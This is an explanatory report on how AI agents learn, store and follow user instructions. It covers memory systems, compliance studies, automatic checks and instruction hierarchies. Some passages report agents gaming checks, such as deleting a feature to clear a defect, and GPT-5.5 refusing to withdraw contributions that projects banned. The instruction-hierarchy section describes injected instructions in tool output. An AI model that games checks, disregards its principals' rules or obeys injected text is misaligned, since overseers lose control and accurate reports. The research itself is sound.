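Next, the system has to extract an instruction that makes sense without the conversation. A good version would be "When editing this project, preserve the reason for each workaround; rewording is fine." If the system shortened this to "Keep workarounds", an agent might keep the retry long after the team had replaced the proxy. In the same test, two independent judges agreed that TellOnce had preserved the behaviour, scope and conditions of 105 of the 120 lasting instructions. Extraction is harder when the user never states the preference. *HabitusMem* (2026) gives the example of a gift for a friend, which reveals little about the buyer's own taste.

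The developer made the scope fairly clear by saying "in this project". Without those words, the system would have to guess whether the preference covered one file, one project or all the developer's work. Some products set the scope by where they store the note. Claude Code's auto memory belongs to a single project, which suits this correction but is too narrow for "Reply in Portuguese". A chat assistant with one general memory is more likely to apply a preference too broadly, such as by carrying it from one client's letters into another's. When TellOnce can't determine the scope, it creates no rule, so the user may have to repeat the correction.

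The developer may already have the rule "Delete comments that explain what the code does", and the new correction should become an exception to it. Just adding the correction to the list would give the agent two rules that seem to conflict, while replacing the old rule would discard a preference the developer still has. Zhou and colleagues tested merging on 16 real corrections from three users. TellOnce chose the right kind of update in 15 cases, but it also identified the right existing rule in only 13. Most of the errors involved several similar rules.

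A month later, the developer asks the agent to "simplify the network code". The request mentions neither comments nor workarounds, so a search for similar wording could easily miss the rule. TellOnce instead uses a model to pick the rules that apply. On 16 test tasks, it found 93.3% of the relevant rules in a library of 47, but only 80.0% in a library of 497. With the larger library, irrelevant rules also rose from about 15% of its selections to 30%.

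Finally, the agent has to follow the rule while it works. Where possible, TellOnce prepares a check in advance. For this rule, a model compares the comment before and after the edit. "Legacy proxy drops idle connections; retry once" passes because it still gives the reason. If the agent keeps the retry but removes the reason, the check fails and the software can prompt the agent to revise the comment. If the software has no record of the old comment, the result is "unknown", which neither counts as compliance nor triggers a revision.

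Many preferences can't be checked this way. In a test with 31 rules, the software couldn't observe enough to judge 19 of them reliably, and TellOnce correctly created no checks for those. It produced a fully validated check for eight of the other 12. Rules without a check still reach the agent as written guidance.

Errors add up across these steps. Multiplying the success rates for a correct rule (105 of 120), the right kind of update (15 of 16) and retrieval from the smaller library (93.3%) suggests that about 77% of lasting corrections would reach the agent intact in a relevant task. With the larger library, the figure is about 66%. The estimate is rough because the rates come from separate small tests and may not be independent. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark that scores memory systems at each stage, also found that errors in extraction and updating accumulate and affect later answers.

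### How much the checks help

Zhou and colleagues tested the last two steps in the diagnostic that supplied the worked example's compliance rates. They built the stores of preferences from 123 correction records and kept the other 19 for testing. Compliance was 31.6% with nothing stored, 42.5% with Mem0, 55.0% with all the written rules in context, and 70.1% with scoped rules that a checker applied during the work.

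Mem0's low score isn't due to retrieval alone. Its entry for the complaint about debug files describes the user, who "prefers cleanup of debug artifacts", whereas the written rule specifies what the agent should do before stopping. The researchers also wrote the 29 rules by hand. It is better to compare the checked rules with a list of only the relevant written rules, which covered the same preferences and scored 54.0%. The checked versions also spelled out when each rule applied, so part of the 16-point gain may come from clearer wording.

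Agents that failed had often acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan, but finished the task without following it. Others treated the preference as less important than the task. Zhou and colleagues call this the access–compliance gap. With checking, the average model followed between four and five more of the 29 preferences. All 29 came from one user, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

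Their main experiments tested the whole process, starting with an empty memory. Simulated users with three different sets of preferences corrected agents during a learning phase. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The experiments used travel planning from the benchmark MemoryArena and a second benchmark, ClawArena, in which files and information change during the work. The table shows the percentage of test questions on which an agent violated at least one applicable preference.

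| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as plain text | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 12.6 |
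| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

On MemoryArena, most of the improvement came from the learned rules themselves, which agents followed fairly well as plain text. Checks mattered more on ClawArena, especially for Haiku, which violated a preference on 86.3% of questions even when given all the rules. TellOnce's small lead over PGMem with Sol on MemoryArena could easily be due to chance, because results varied a lot between the three simulated users. Task scores changed little.

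The table may make TellOnce look better than it is. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, learned the rules, ran the checks and scored the violations. Mem0 and PGMem also used it to manage their memories, but only TellOnce used it to check and correct answers before they were scored. The scorer couldn't see which method had produced an answer, but it may still have favoured answers that had already passed the same model's checks. TellOnce also used extra computation, which the researchers didn't match across methods.

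Another limitation is that the users were simulated. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulation procedure with 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. It was good at predicting when a researcher would correct an agent, but its corrections identified the researcher's preference only 66.8% of the time. The experiments also didn't follow people whose preferences kept changing, which is when merging would matter most.

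The researchers also tested whether TellOnce could learn from feedback about correctness rather than personal preferences. After TellOnce had learned from 60 coding tasks, Luna's first answers to 49 new tasks had an average quality score of 38.2, compared with 36.4 without memory. Sol's average was 38.6 with TellOnce and 37.0 without it. Past corrections seem to help an assistant follow a user's preferences much more than they help it write better code.

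Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, report an even higher compliance rate for a similar approach. Their system turns corrections into commands and inserts each one at the point in the work where it applies. It reached 95% compliance, compared with 55% for simple retrieval, and added about a tenth as much text. They tested it with simulated tools on 71 scenarios from a benchmark they designed themselves, so the rate may well be lower in ordinary work.

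### Remembering a preference without using it

Chat assistants show a similar gap, though their users more often mention a preference in passing than correct an answer. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to polish an email that mentions a peanut allergy. The assistant stores the allergy, but when the user later asks for a Thai dish, it recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

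To find out how often this happens, they tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of 50 invented people. They asked about each preference directly, with questions such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In a separate session, they made a related request that didn't mention the preference, such as asking for help planning a spring picnic. The utilization rate is the share of preferences the system took into account in the related request, out of those it recalled when asked directly.

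GPT-4o-mini's utilization rate was 16.3% with the whole history in its context window and 54.6% with memories extracted by Mem0. Even the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history, used only about two-thirds of what it could recall. Rates were lowest for preferences about health and therapy, which are among those where a mistake could do the most harm.

Recall depended heavily on how the user had expressed the preference. Mem0 recalled 97.7% of preferences that users stated outright, 30.9% of those that came up incidentally in another task, and 52.3% of those it had to infer from a conversation about a related topic. Incidental preferences were harder to recall than inferred ones, probably because nothing in the conversation marked them as important. An explicit correction like the one about workarounds is therefore among the easiest preferences to learn.

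Feng and colleagues then examined 722 cases in which the agent with Mem0 recalled a preference but didn't use it. They gave the model the original passage from the conversation and, if that didn't help, a plain statement of the preference. The passage alone fixed 30.7% of the cases, so retrieval had probably failed there. The plain statement fixed another 53.0%, which suggests the model had trouble extracting the preference from the passage. In the remaining 16.2%, the model didn't act on the preference even when it was stated plainly.

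That last figure looks low next to the 45% of written rules that agents violated in the diagnostic. But a chat assistant only has to apply one preference to one answer, while a coding agent may have to remember a rule through many steps. The 722 cases also left out preferences that the model had already used successfully.

The utilization rates may be somewhat too low, because an answer passed only if it reflected the preference better than one the same model wrote without memory. An answer that suited the user could therefore fail if the one written without memory suited them equally well. But the task was also easier than it would be with a real history, because each invented user had revealed each preference in a single passage, with little contradictory evidence.

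### Whether people prefer the results

Even when an assistant uses a memory correctly, the user may not like the answer any better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, one with some of the person's memories and one without. The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories.

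| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memories | Preferred answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The more the model tried to personalize its answers, the less people liked them. With the middle instruction, people preferred GPT-5.2's and Claude Opus 5's answers with memories, but they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memories, by 59.5% to 30.7%. Memories helped most when they were relevant and the answer didn't assume more about the person than the memories justified.

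These percentages don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers selected pairs in which the memories had made a substantial difference. The choices were also fairly unstable. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. Most of the memories concerned a person's background, tastes and recent events. Someone who has told an agent to keep workaround comments will probably welcome that change more than an unexpected reference to their job, because they asked for it.

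The study also casts doubt on automatic scoring. Among pairs where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memories 45.0% of the time, while a model judge chose it 67.2% of the time. Feng and colleagues used a model to judge whether answers reflected a preference, and human reviewers mostly agreed with it, but an answer can clearly reflect a user's preference and still be one the user doesn't want.

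### Learned or written instructions

The main advantage of learned instructions is that they take less effort. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), agents that learned from earlier sessions completed more tasks over a series of 20 than agents without memory, and needed less effort from the user.

In return, users give up much of the choice about what to store. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 entries from people's ChatGPT memories and found that users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them to be stored. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates. The first study identified requests by words such as "remember" and "save", so it would have missed "From now on, use metric units". Users may therefore have wanted to keep some of the other entries. Still, most users probably couldn't list what their assistant has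 stored.

It's also hard for a user to see how broadly a system has generalized a correction. If "Keep the workaround reasons in this project" becomes "The user likes detailed comments", the next file may look fine because the agent has kept the reason for the retry. The mistake only becomes obvious when the agent starts adding long comments everywhere. Someone who writes a rule at least knows its wording, even if an agent later misreads it.

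A quick look at each new entry would catch many of these errors. With the values from the worked example, a memory retrieved by Mem0 saves about 1.1 seconds per session, which would make up for five seconds of reading after about five sessions. Rereading a hundred entries every week would take far more time than they save, so it makes sense to review memories when the system stores them or when the assistant does something odd.

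Learning seems the better default for personal preferences when getting them wrong would do little harm. A written rule is safer when the exact wording matters, when a mistake would be serious, or when other people need the instruction too. The workaround rule probably belongs in the project's instruction file, since a colleague's agent could delete the same comments. The developer can check and correct the learned version, then ask the agent to move it there.

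### What users can inspect and change

Claude Code makes its learned notes fairly easy to inspect. Anthropic describes four kinds: notes about the user, feedback on the agent's work, project decisions, and where to find outside information. The workaround correction would count as feedback. Claude Code displays a message such as "Saved 2 memories" when it stores something. It doesn't save something in every session, so a developer who cares about a correction should look for that message. The `/memory` command opens the files for the user to edit, and Claude Code also records when it last changed a note.

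According to Anthropic, the Claude chat apps keep a summary that users can read and edit, with a separate memory for each project. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* explains that users who want Claude to remember something in every project can add it to the Profile section of the memory menu. Users can choose whether Claude may remember sensitive topics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that the company notifies users each time Claude saves something on such a topic, and that Claude never stores certain details, such as government ID numbers.

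ChatGPT has moved further away from a list of separate instructions. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that combines information from many conversations and keeps it up to date, without waiting for the user to say "remember". According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI says that this raised adherence to preferences from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. By the company's own measure, ChatGPT still didn't follow the preference in more than a quarter of cases.

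Selecting "Don't mention this again" in the resulting summary makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory completely to delete the entry and the chat where they first shared the information, along with any other copies in files or connected apps. Users can also mark a source below an answer as not relevant. They can return to the older list of individual memories where that option is available.

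Some users have good reason to want that list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who uses memory to configure ChatGPT asks for exact entries that the software can't merge or rewrite. A summary such as "values well-documented code" may be true, but it leaves out the original instruction about what to do with workaround comments.

*FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, warns that they can store more about people than their controls reveal, so even a careful user may not be able to see everything stored. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), interviewees asked for ways to view, edit and filter individual memories, and to find out why the assistant had used one. TellOnce stores the user's original words with each rule it learns. A product that displayed those words would let the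 developer see at once if the system had dropped "in this project" from the correction.

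## Checking whether instructions are followed

A user can correct the wording of a stored instruction and still gain nothing from it, because nothing alerts them when an agent ignores it. The person with the debug files may store the rule, stop looking for leftover files, and find a dozen a month later. To know whether an instruction saves anything, someone has to measure, at least roughly, how much it raises the compliance rate (q − b in the break-even formula).

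### Compliance in real projects

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction files with the changes that agents later made. The study used 621 versions of files written for GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, and 6,541 agent commits from 268 repositories. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files, but the researchers could test only the 6,550 or so that required a specific action visible in the changed files. "Run the linter before committing" didn't qualify, because the files look the same whether or not the agent ran it.

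For each remaining instruction, a second model wrote ten scripts to check compliance and ten pairs of invented commits, each pair containing one commit that followed the instruction and one that didn't. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two of these tests and another script largely agreed with it. This produced working checks for 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 applied to at least one real commit.

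The average compliance rate per instruction was 59.8%, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of instructions in every applicable commit and 37.3% in none, leaving 8.3% in between. Small samples explain part of this split. Half the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and the 540 that applied to just one had to have a rate of either 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five applicable commits, agents still followed 86.2% either always or never, so a team that spot-checks a few instructions learns little about the rest.

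The reported share of instructions that agents never followed is probably an overestimate. One of the researchers reviewed 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 did what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example in the file, such as a particular file name, as the requirement. A script with this fault could fail every commit it checks. The scripts also read whole files, so they could count existing violations against an agent.

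Other errors could make compliance look higher than it was. Most of the scripts passed any commit that contained nothing relevant, and although the researchers filtered commits by file type, some irrelevant ones probably got through. The researchers also had no commits made without the instruction to compare against, so agents might have done many of the same things anyway.

The table shows the categories with at least 50 tested instructions.

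| Category | Instructions tested | Average compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the software | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

When Voria and colleagues left out instructions with little evidence, only the gap between implementation details and testing remained significant. The development process category, which includes rules about branches and commit messages, had the lowest rate in the table, but only seven of its instructions applied to five or more commits.

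Copilot's average was 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Only its lead over Claude Code held up in the stricter analysis. These results don't establish that Copilot follows instructions better, because the three agents worked in different repositories with different instructions.

### Length, position and contradictions

When an agent ignores a rule, people often blame the file's length or move the rule to the top. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested such explanations in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The instruction was to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, a trivial marker that agents never add by themselves and that a program can easily detect. The main comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five web programming tasks.

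| What varied | Conditions | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position in a 250-line file | Five places from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of instruction files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| A second file that contradicts the rule | Absent and present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

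None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A further analysis favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. The evidence for no effect is weaker for position and for splitting the text across files, where an effect of a few percentage points remains possible.

So moving an ignored rule to the top of the file is unlikely to help. The result on length doesn't show how many rules a file should hold, because the extra lines were general project guidance, unlike the demanding rules in the earlier experiments with long lists. A model may also still follow a rule to add a one-line marker in a crowded file where it would miss a harder rule.

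The task made much more difference. Agents marked 84.4% of functions when they built a button and 45.1% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. The model mattered too. With the same file, Sonnet marked 67.7% of functions and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 marked 54.9%.

Compliance also fell as a session went on. With each function the agent wrote, the odds of it carrying the marker fell by about 5.6%. An agent that starts with a 75% chance of complying, or odds of 3 to 1, would have about a 63% chance ten functions later. The finding is exploratory, because McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and hadn't planned to test for it. On one of the three longer tasks, compliance didn't decline overall, and on another the odds fell by about 17% per function. Every session consisted of a single request, so the experiment provides little evidence about long conversations, in which compaction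 may remove the rule altogether.

These sessions suggest another reason why so many instructions in real projects appeared to have no effect. On the three longer tasks, agents marked about 62% of functions, but McMillan's counts imply that they left at least one function unmarked in at least 97% of sessions. A script that passes a commit only if every function complies would have failed nearly all of those sessions. Some of the 37.3% of instructions that agents "never" followed may therefore be ones they followed most of the time, but never throughout a whole commit.

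### Rules that tell an agent to stop

Many open-source projects now have rules about contributions made with AI. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 issues from 49 such projects. Some ban AI contributions, while others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks before submitting, or leave a particular step to a human.

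The researchers first ran the agents on the projects as they were, then repeated the runs with the relevant rule quoted in AGENTS.md. In a separate condition, they sent an agent that had broken a rule one message naming the rule and asking it to fix its submission. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance rates among the four agents.

| What the rule requires | Unaided | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | After one message |
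|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Don't contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | Not estimated | 0–33% |

Agents sometimes followed the rules that added a step, but in unaided runs they never followed the two kinds that required restraint. Lack of awareness explains only part of this. Excluding projects whose rule loads automatically, agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 3.5% of unaided runs. But GPT-5.5 kept its work in all 30 cases even when a message told it that the project banned AI contributions and asked it to withdraw. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents accept instructions to extend their work more readily than instructions to undo it, which fits the results, though they didn't test the cause.

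An agent that never complies in a small sample may still comply sometimes. With no refusals in 30 runs, the true refusal rate could be as high as 11.6%. The rule about leaving a step to a human had only nine or ten valid runs per agent, so the true compliance rate could be as high as about a third.

GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 23 of 25 runs with the rule quoted in its instruction file and in 23 of 25 without the quotation, so compliance was high but the instruction produced no gain.

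### Comparing runs with and without the line

A user can test whether an instruction makes a difference by giving an agent the same task several times with the instruction and several times without it. When McMillan did this for the marker, agents marked none of 524 functions across 50 sessions with no instruction file, and 67.7% of 529 across 50 sessions with one. Most useful instructions are for things that agents sometimes do anyway, so the runs without the instruction matter even more for them than for the marker.

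For the rule about debug files, the test could go like this:

1. Choose a task that triggers the rule, such as a bug that agents usually investigate by writing a throwaway script. Word the request as the user normally would, without mentioning cleanup.
2. Define compliance before the first run. Here, the agent complies if the only new files left at the end belong to the fix. A script can list the new files, but a person may have to judge the doubtful ones.
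3. Remove other copies of the rule, including any in the home folder or in the agent's learned notes. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, took similar care when testing an automatic checker, and deleted every trace of it from the projects and their history before the runs without it.
4. Start each run in a new session, from the same saved state of the project and with the same model and settings. Alternate between the two versions, so that any change in the service affects both.
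5. Count each session once. A session that leaves six debug files is one failure, because whatever caused the first probably caused the others.

Suppose the agent cleans up in 7 of 10 sessions with the line and in 3 of 10 without it. The estimated gain is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 67 points by Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two proportions from small samples. So the line may be very useful or do nothing.

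If another ten runs of each version bring the totals to 14 of 20 and 6 of 20, the estimate is still 40 points, but the interval narrows to between 9 and 62. The line now very probably helps, but it is less certain that it helps enough. With the values in the worked example, an instruction needs a gain of nearly nine points to break even in each session, before counting the time spent writing it. The ten minutes of writing are recovered after about 36 sessions if the gain is 40 points, about 21 if it is 62, and thousands if it is at the bottom of the interval.

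Even if the agent cleans up in all 20 sessions with the line, it might still fail in up to about 17% of future ones. That failure rate is acceptable for leftover debug files but not for deleted data, so a rule against deleting data doesn't replace backups.

Twenty runs of one task are also weak evidence about other tasks. McMillan's results for the button and the sidebar differed by 39 points with the same instruction, so four tasks with five runs each are more informative than one task with 20. With four tasks, the interval above is somewhat too narrow, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. At least one task should test whether the instruction is missing an exception, for example by requesting a log file that the user wants to keep.

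If compliance is high both with and without the line, the user can delete the line and test again after changing models. If compliance is low in both cases, the agent may not be loading the line, which is worth checking before rewriting it. If compliance is lower with the line than without it, the difference may be chance, or the line may be confusing the agent.

The runs are fairly cheap. In Wynter's experiment, a run in which an agent reviewed and repaired a small change cost an average of 6 cents with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 91 cents with the larger Claude Fable 5.1, so 40 similar runs would cost between about $2 and $36. The user's time is a bigger obstacle. If the test takes 15 minutes to set up, the total time spent rises from 10 minutes to 25, and the break-even point moves from 36 sessions to 89. A team of ten gets through 89 sessions in nine working days, but one person needs about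 four months. For a personal one-line preference, tallying corrections for a few weeks before and after storing it makes more sense, even though the tasks will differ.

### When a check should replace the text

If the agent loads a clear instruction and still breaks it, better wording may help a little, but an automatic check is often the better investment. The check has to be something a program can decide, or at least something a model can judge from the available evidence. Some of the instructions used as examples so far would suit different methods:

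| Instruction | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| Never push directly to the main branch | Block the command |
| Remove temporary files before stopping | List new files at the end and send the agent back if any look temporary |
| Store amounts of money as whole cents | Search the billing code for decimal amounts |
| Preserve the reason for each workaround | Have a model compare the old and new comments and warn about a loss |
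| Make failures visible to whoever runs the script | None that is reliable, so keep the text |

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that generates such checks from an instruction file. The system first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense outside its section of the file, then turns it into a block on certain commands, a search for patterns in the code, or a test of which parts of the software depend on which. A model checks the rules that need judgement, but it can only issue warnings. If an agent tries a forbidden command, the system stops it and displays the rule with the correct alternative. Unlike a line in the instruction file, this message takes up context only when the agent makes the mistake.

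Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using instruction files generated from the projects' existing documentation and settings. GPT-5.2 finished 67.0% of tasks without a violation when it had only the file in context, and 88.3% with ContextCov's checks and up to five rounds of corrections. It also solved slightly more tasks with the checks, 57.3% compared with 53.0%. The average task took 422 seconds instead of 328, but the agent, not the user, spends most of the extra time.

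Part of the gain in compliance comes from the test's design, because the same checks both corrected the agent and scored it. An agent could satisfy a faulty check and count as compliant. When people reviewed 384 violations reported in the projects' existing code, they confirmed 82.8%, so roughly one report in six was false. ContextCov also applies vague rules strictly. It turns "Use pnpm" into a block on three other package managers throughout the project, even if whoever wrote the rule meant only one folder. A developer should therefore read each generated check before letting it block anything, just as they would read a learned instruction.

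A third group of runs used a language model as the reviewer instead of executable checks, and only 50.3% of those tasks ended without a violation. The comparison with the other groups is hard to trust, because the paper reports 151 clean results out of 300 for these runs under both the executable checks and the model's own review, and one set may have been copied by mistake. If the figure is correct, the reviews made compliance worse.

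### What checks cost and what they miss

Wynter's experiment gives the clearest figures on cost. It used 25 small changes to open-source projects, with 31 defects planted in them. Most of the defects broke project rules, such as by adding a command without its required test. Three Claude models tried to repair each change five times alone and five times with reports from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. A repair counted as a success only if the code compiled and kept its feature. The last two columns show the average cost divided by the success rate.

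| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with checker | Cost per change, alone | Cost per change, with checker | Cost per successful repair, alone | Cost per successful repair, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.61 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 | $0.13 | $0.19 |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 | $2.03 | $1.86 |

The checker roughly doubled or tripled the cost per attempt, but changed the cost per successful repair much less. It also made model size less important. Sonnet with the checker repaired twice as many changes as Fable alone, at less than a fifth of the cost.

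At $60 an hour, a three-minute correction costs $3. The checker is therefore worth an extra 11 cents per change with Sonnet if it prevents one correction in every 27 changes, and an extra 82 cents with Fable if it prevents one in about four. These figures exclude licences and the work of giving the checker each project's rules. That work is necessary because nine free code analysis tools without project-specific rules found only eight of the 31 defects.

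The improvement in repairs may be smaller elsewhere. Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, and had configured it with the rules that the planted defects broke. The agents with the checker also had more specific instructions and could take a second session, so the reports weren't the only difference.

Agents can satisfy a check in ways its author didn't intend. Working alone, Fable got rid of the defect in 44 of 125 runs by removing the feature that contained it, usually by deleting a new file. With CodeAssure's reports this never happened, but only because the checker also reported deleted files. When Wynter turned off the reporting of deleted files, Fable removed the feature in 17 runs and Sonnet in 29. A check for debug files needs similar protection. If it only looks for names that begin with `debug_`, an agent can pass by renaming the file, and if it rejects every new file,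 an agent can pass by deleting part of the fix.

A check can also make an agent less thorough. One of the changes had broken four calls to the same function, but CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs with that report, Haiku fixed the one call and stopped. Without the checker, it had repaired all four every time. A report should therefore include a reminder to look for other cases of the same problem. For the same reason, an instruction should stay in the file if the check covers only part of it.

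Rules against doing something should be enforced by a check outside the agent's control. Agents rarely withdrew a banned contribution in response to a message afterwards, so Yang and colleagues recommend blocking the merge or requiring a human review. The ban on pushing to the main branch can be enforced in the same way, because the server that hosts the project can reject such a push from any agent or person.

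## When a standing instruction conflicts with a new request

Following a stored instruction isn't always what the user wants. Suppose a user has stored the rule "Keep replies under 100 words" and then writes "Explain in detail how this mortgage works." A 90-word reply would pass any automatic check of the rule, but the user might have to ask again, and might have preferred a 600-word reply that broke it.

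### Four kinds of conflict

| Kind of conflict | Example | What the agent can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Open contradiction | The rule is to use metric units, and the user asks for distances in miles. | Whether the rule still holds afterwards |
| Intended exception | The user writes "Ignore the 100-word limit for this answer." | Nothing important |
| Unforeseen request | The rule is to reply in Portuguese, and the user asks for a letter to a client in Berlin. | Whether the rule's author would have wanted it to apply |
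| Hidden conflict | A company limits the length of all answers, and an employee who doesn't know this asks for a full explanation. | Whether the user would still make the request if they knew about the rule |

When a new request openly contradicts a standing instruction, the agent can usually do what the user has just asked, but it also has to decide whether to keep the rule for next time, unless the user has said that the request is an exception. An unforeseen request falls under the wording of a rule whose writer never considered such a case. For example, an agent might build a background service with print statements because of a rule meant for scripts. Hidden conflicts are the hardest for users to correct, because they have forgotten the rule or never saw it, and so can't tell why, for example, an answer is so short.

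The wording of a request often doesn't show which kind of conflict it is. The person asking about the mortgage may want to lift the limit, may want as much detail as 100 words allow, or may have forgotten that there is a limit. (An instruction file can also conflict with the project's existing code, which usually means that one of them is out of date.)

### Which instruction ranks higher

Developers train models to settle some conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. The hierarchy exists largely for security. Text on a web page shouldn't be able to make an agent email the user's files to a stranger, and a shop's customers shouldn't be able to talk its assistant into revealing other people's orders.

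OpenAI publishes its version in the Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 edition, models should obey users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level. When two conflict, the model should prioritize the letter and spirit of the one with more authority.

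*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition of the spec, ranks platform instructions (OpenAI's own rules) highest, followed by developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. A developer's instruction therefore outranks a user's. The names of the levels have since changed, and UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists those in the December 2025 edition as root, system, developer and user.

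For instructions at the same level, the commentary ranks explicit instructions above implicit ones, and then later ones above earlier ones. These rules conflict in the mortgage example. The 100-word limit is explicit, while the later "in detail" only implies a longer answer, so on a literal reading the limit wins because explicitness is considered before order. Most people who had just typed the request would probably expect the longer answer.

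### How well models keep to the order

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user asked for something that the system prompt ruled out. In others, a tool returned text, such as an email, that contained an instruction the user hadn't given. On average, models upheld the system prompt against the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user's task against the tool's text in 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. In similar tasks without a conflict, the averages were 96.6% and 98.3%, so most of the failures probably came from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task.

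Models followed some rules much more often than others. They stayed on the permitted topics 97.1% of the time and obeyed a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time, but they obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time. Stronger wording increased compliance. On 99 conflicts tested with several wordings, compliance rose from 78.3% for a plain rule to 93.2% for one with extra clauses, such as an order to ignore attempts to override it.

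These results are good for developers but not always for users. If the system prompt bans a format that a user asks for, the model passes most of these tests by leaving the format out, even if it doesn't tell the user why. A model can therefore score well and still leave many users puzzled by a rule they have never seen.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) examines how models fail when instructions conflict. A model can miss the relevant instruction, prioritize the wrong one, or reach the right decision in its reasoning but not follow it in its answer. In one case, a model's reasoning included the instruction not to reveal a secret access code, but its answer contained the code.

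They also gave Gemma 4, an open model from Google, a system prompt that told it to respond only in English, and later asked it to rewrite its previous answer in French. It kept to English 61.7% of the time when there was one unrelated exchange in between, and never when there were eight. But when the researchers asked it separately whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it answered correctly almost every time, so it could still detect the conflict when it had stopped following the rule.

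### When both instructions come from the same person

Kariyappa and Suh count the French answer as a failure because the rule was in the system prompt. But if a user had stored "Only respond in English" last month and now asked for a French version, almost anyone would say the model should write it in French.

The formal definition in the same paper shows why rank doesn't help here. If I is the set of all instructions in the context window, the model should follow the set A:

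A = I without every instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one

If the 100-word limit and the request for detail have the same rank, neither is removed, so A contains both. The model can't follow both, and the definition doesn't determine which to choose.

An instruction's rank can also depend on where the software puts it. Stored instructions in Codex and Claude Code have the same rank as the user's request, but a developer who copies a user's preferences into the system message raises their rank. If the ranking is applied strictly, a preference from last month would then override today's request from the same person. Kariyappa and Suh rank earlier conversation below the current user message, so the request would override the same preference if the user had typed it earlier in the conversation.

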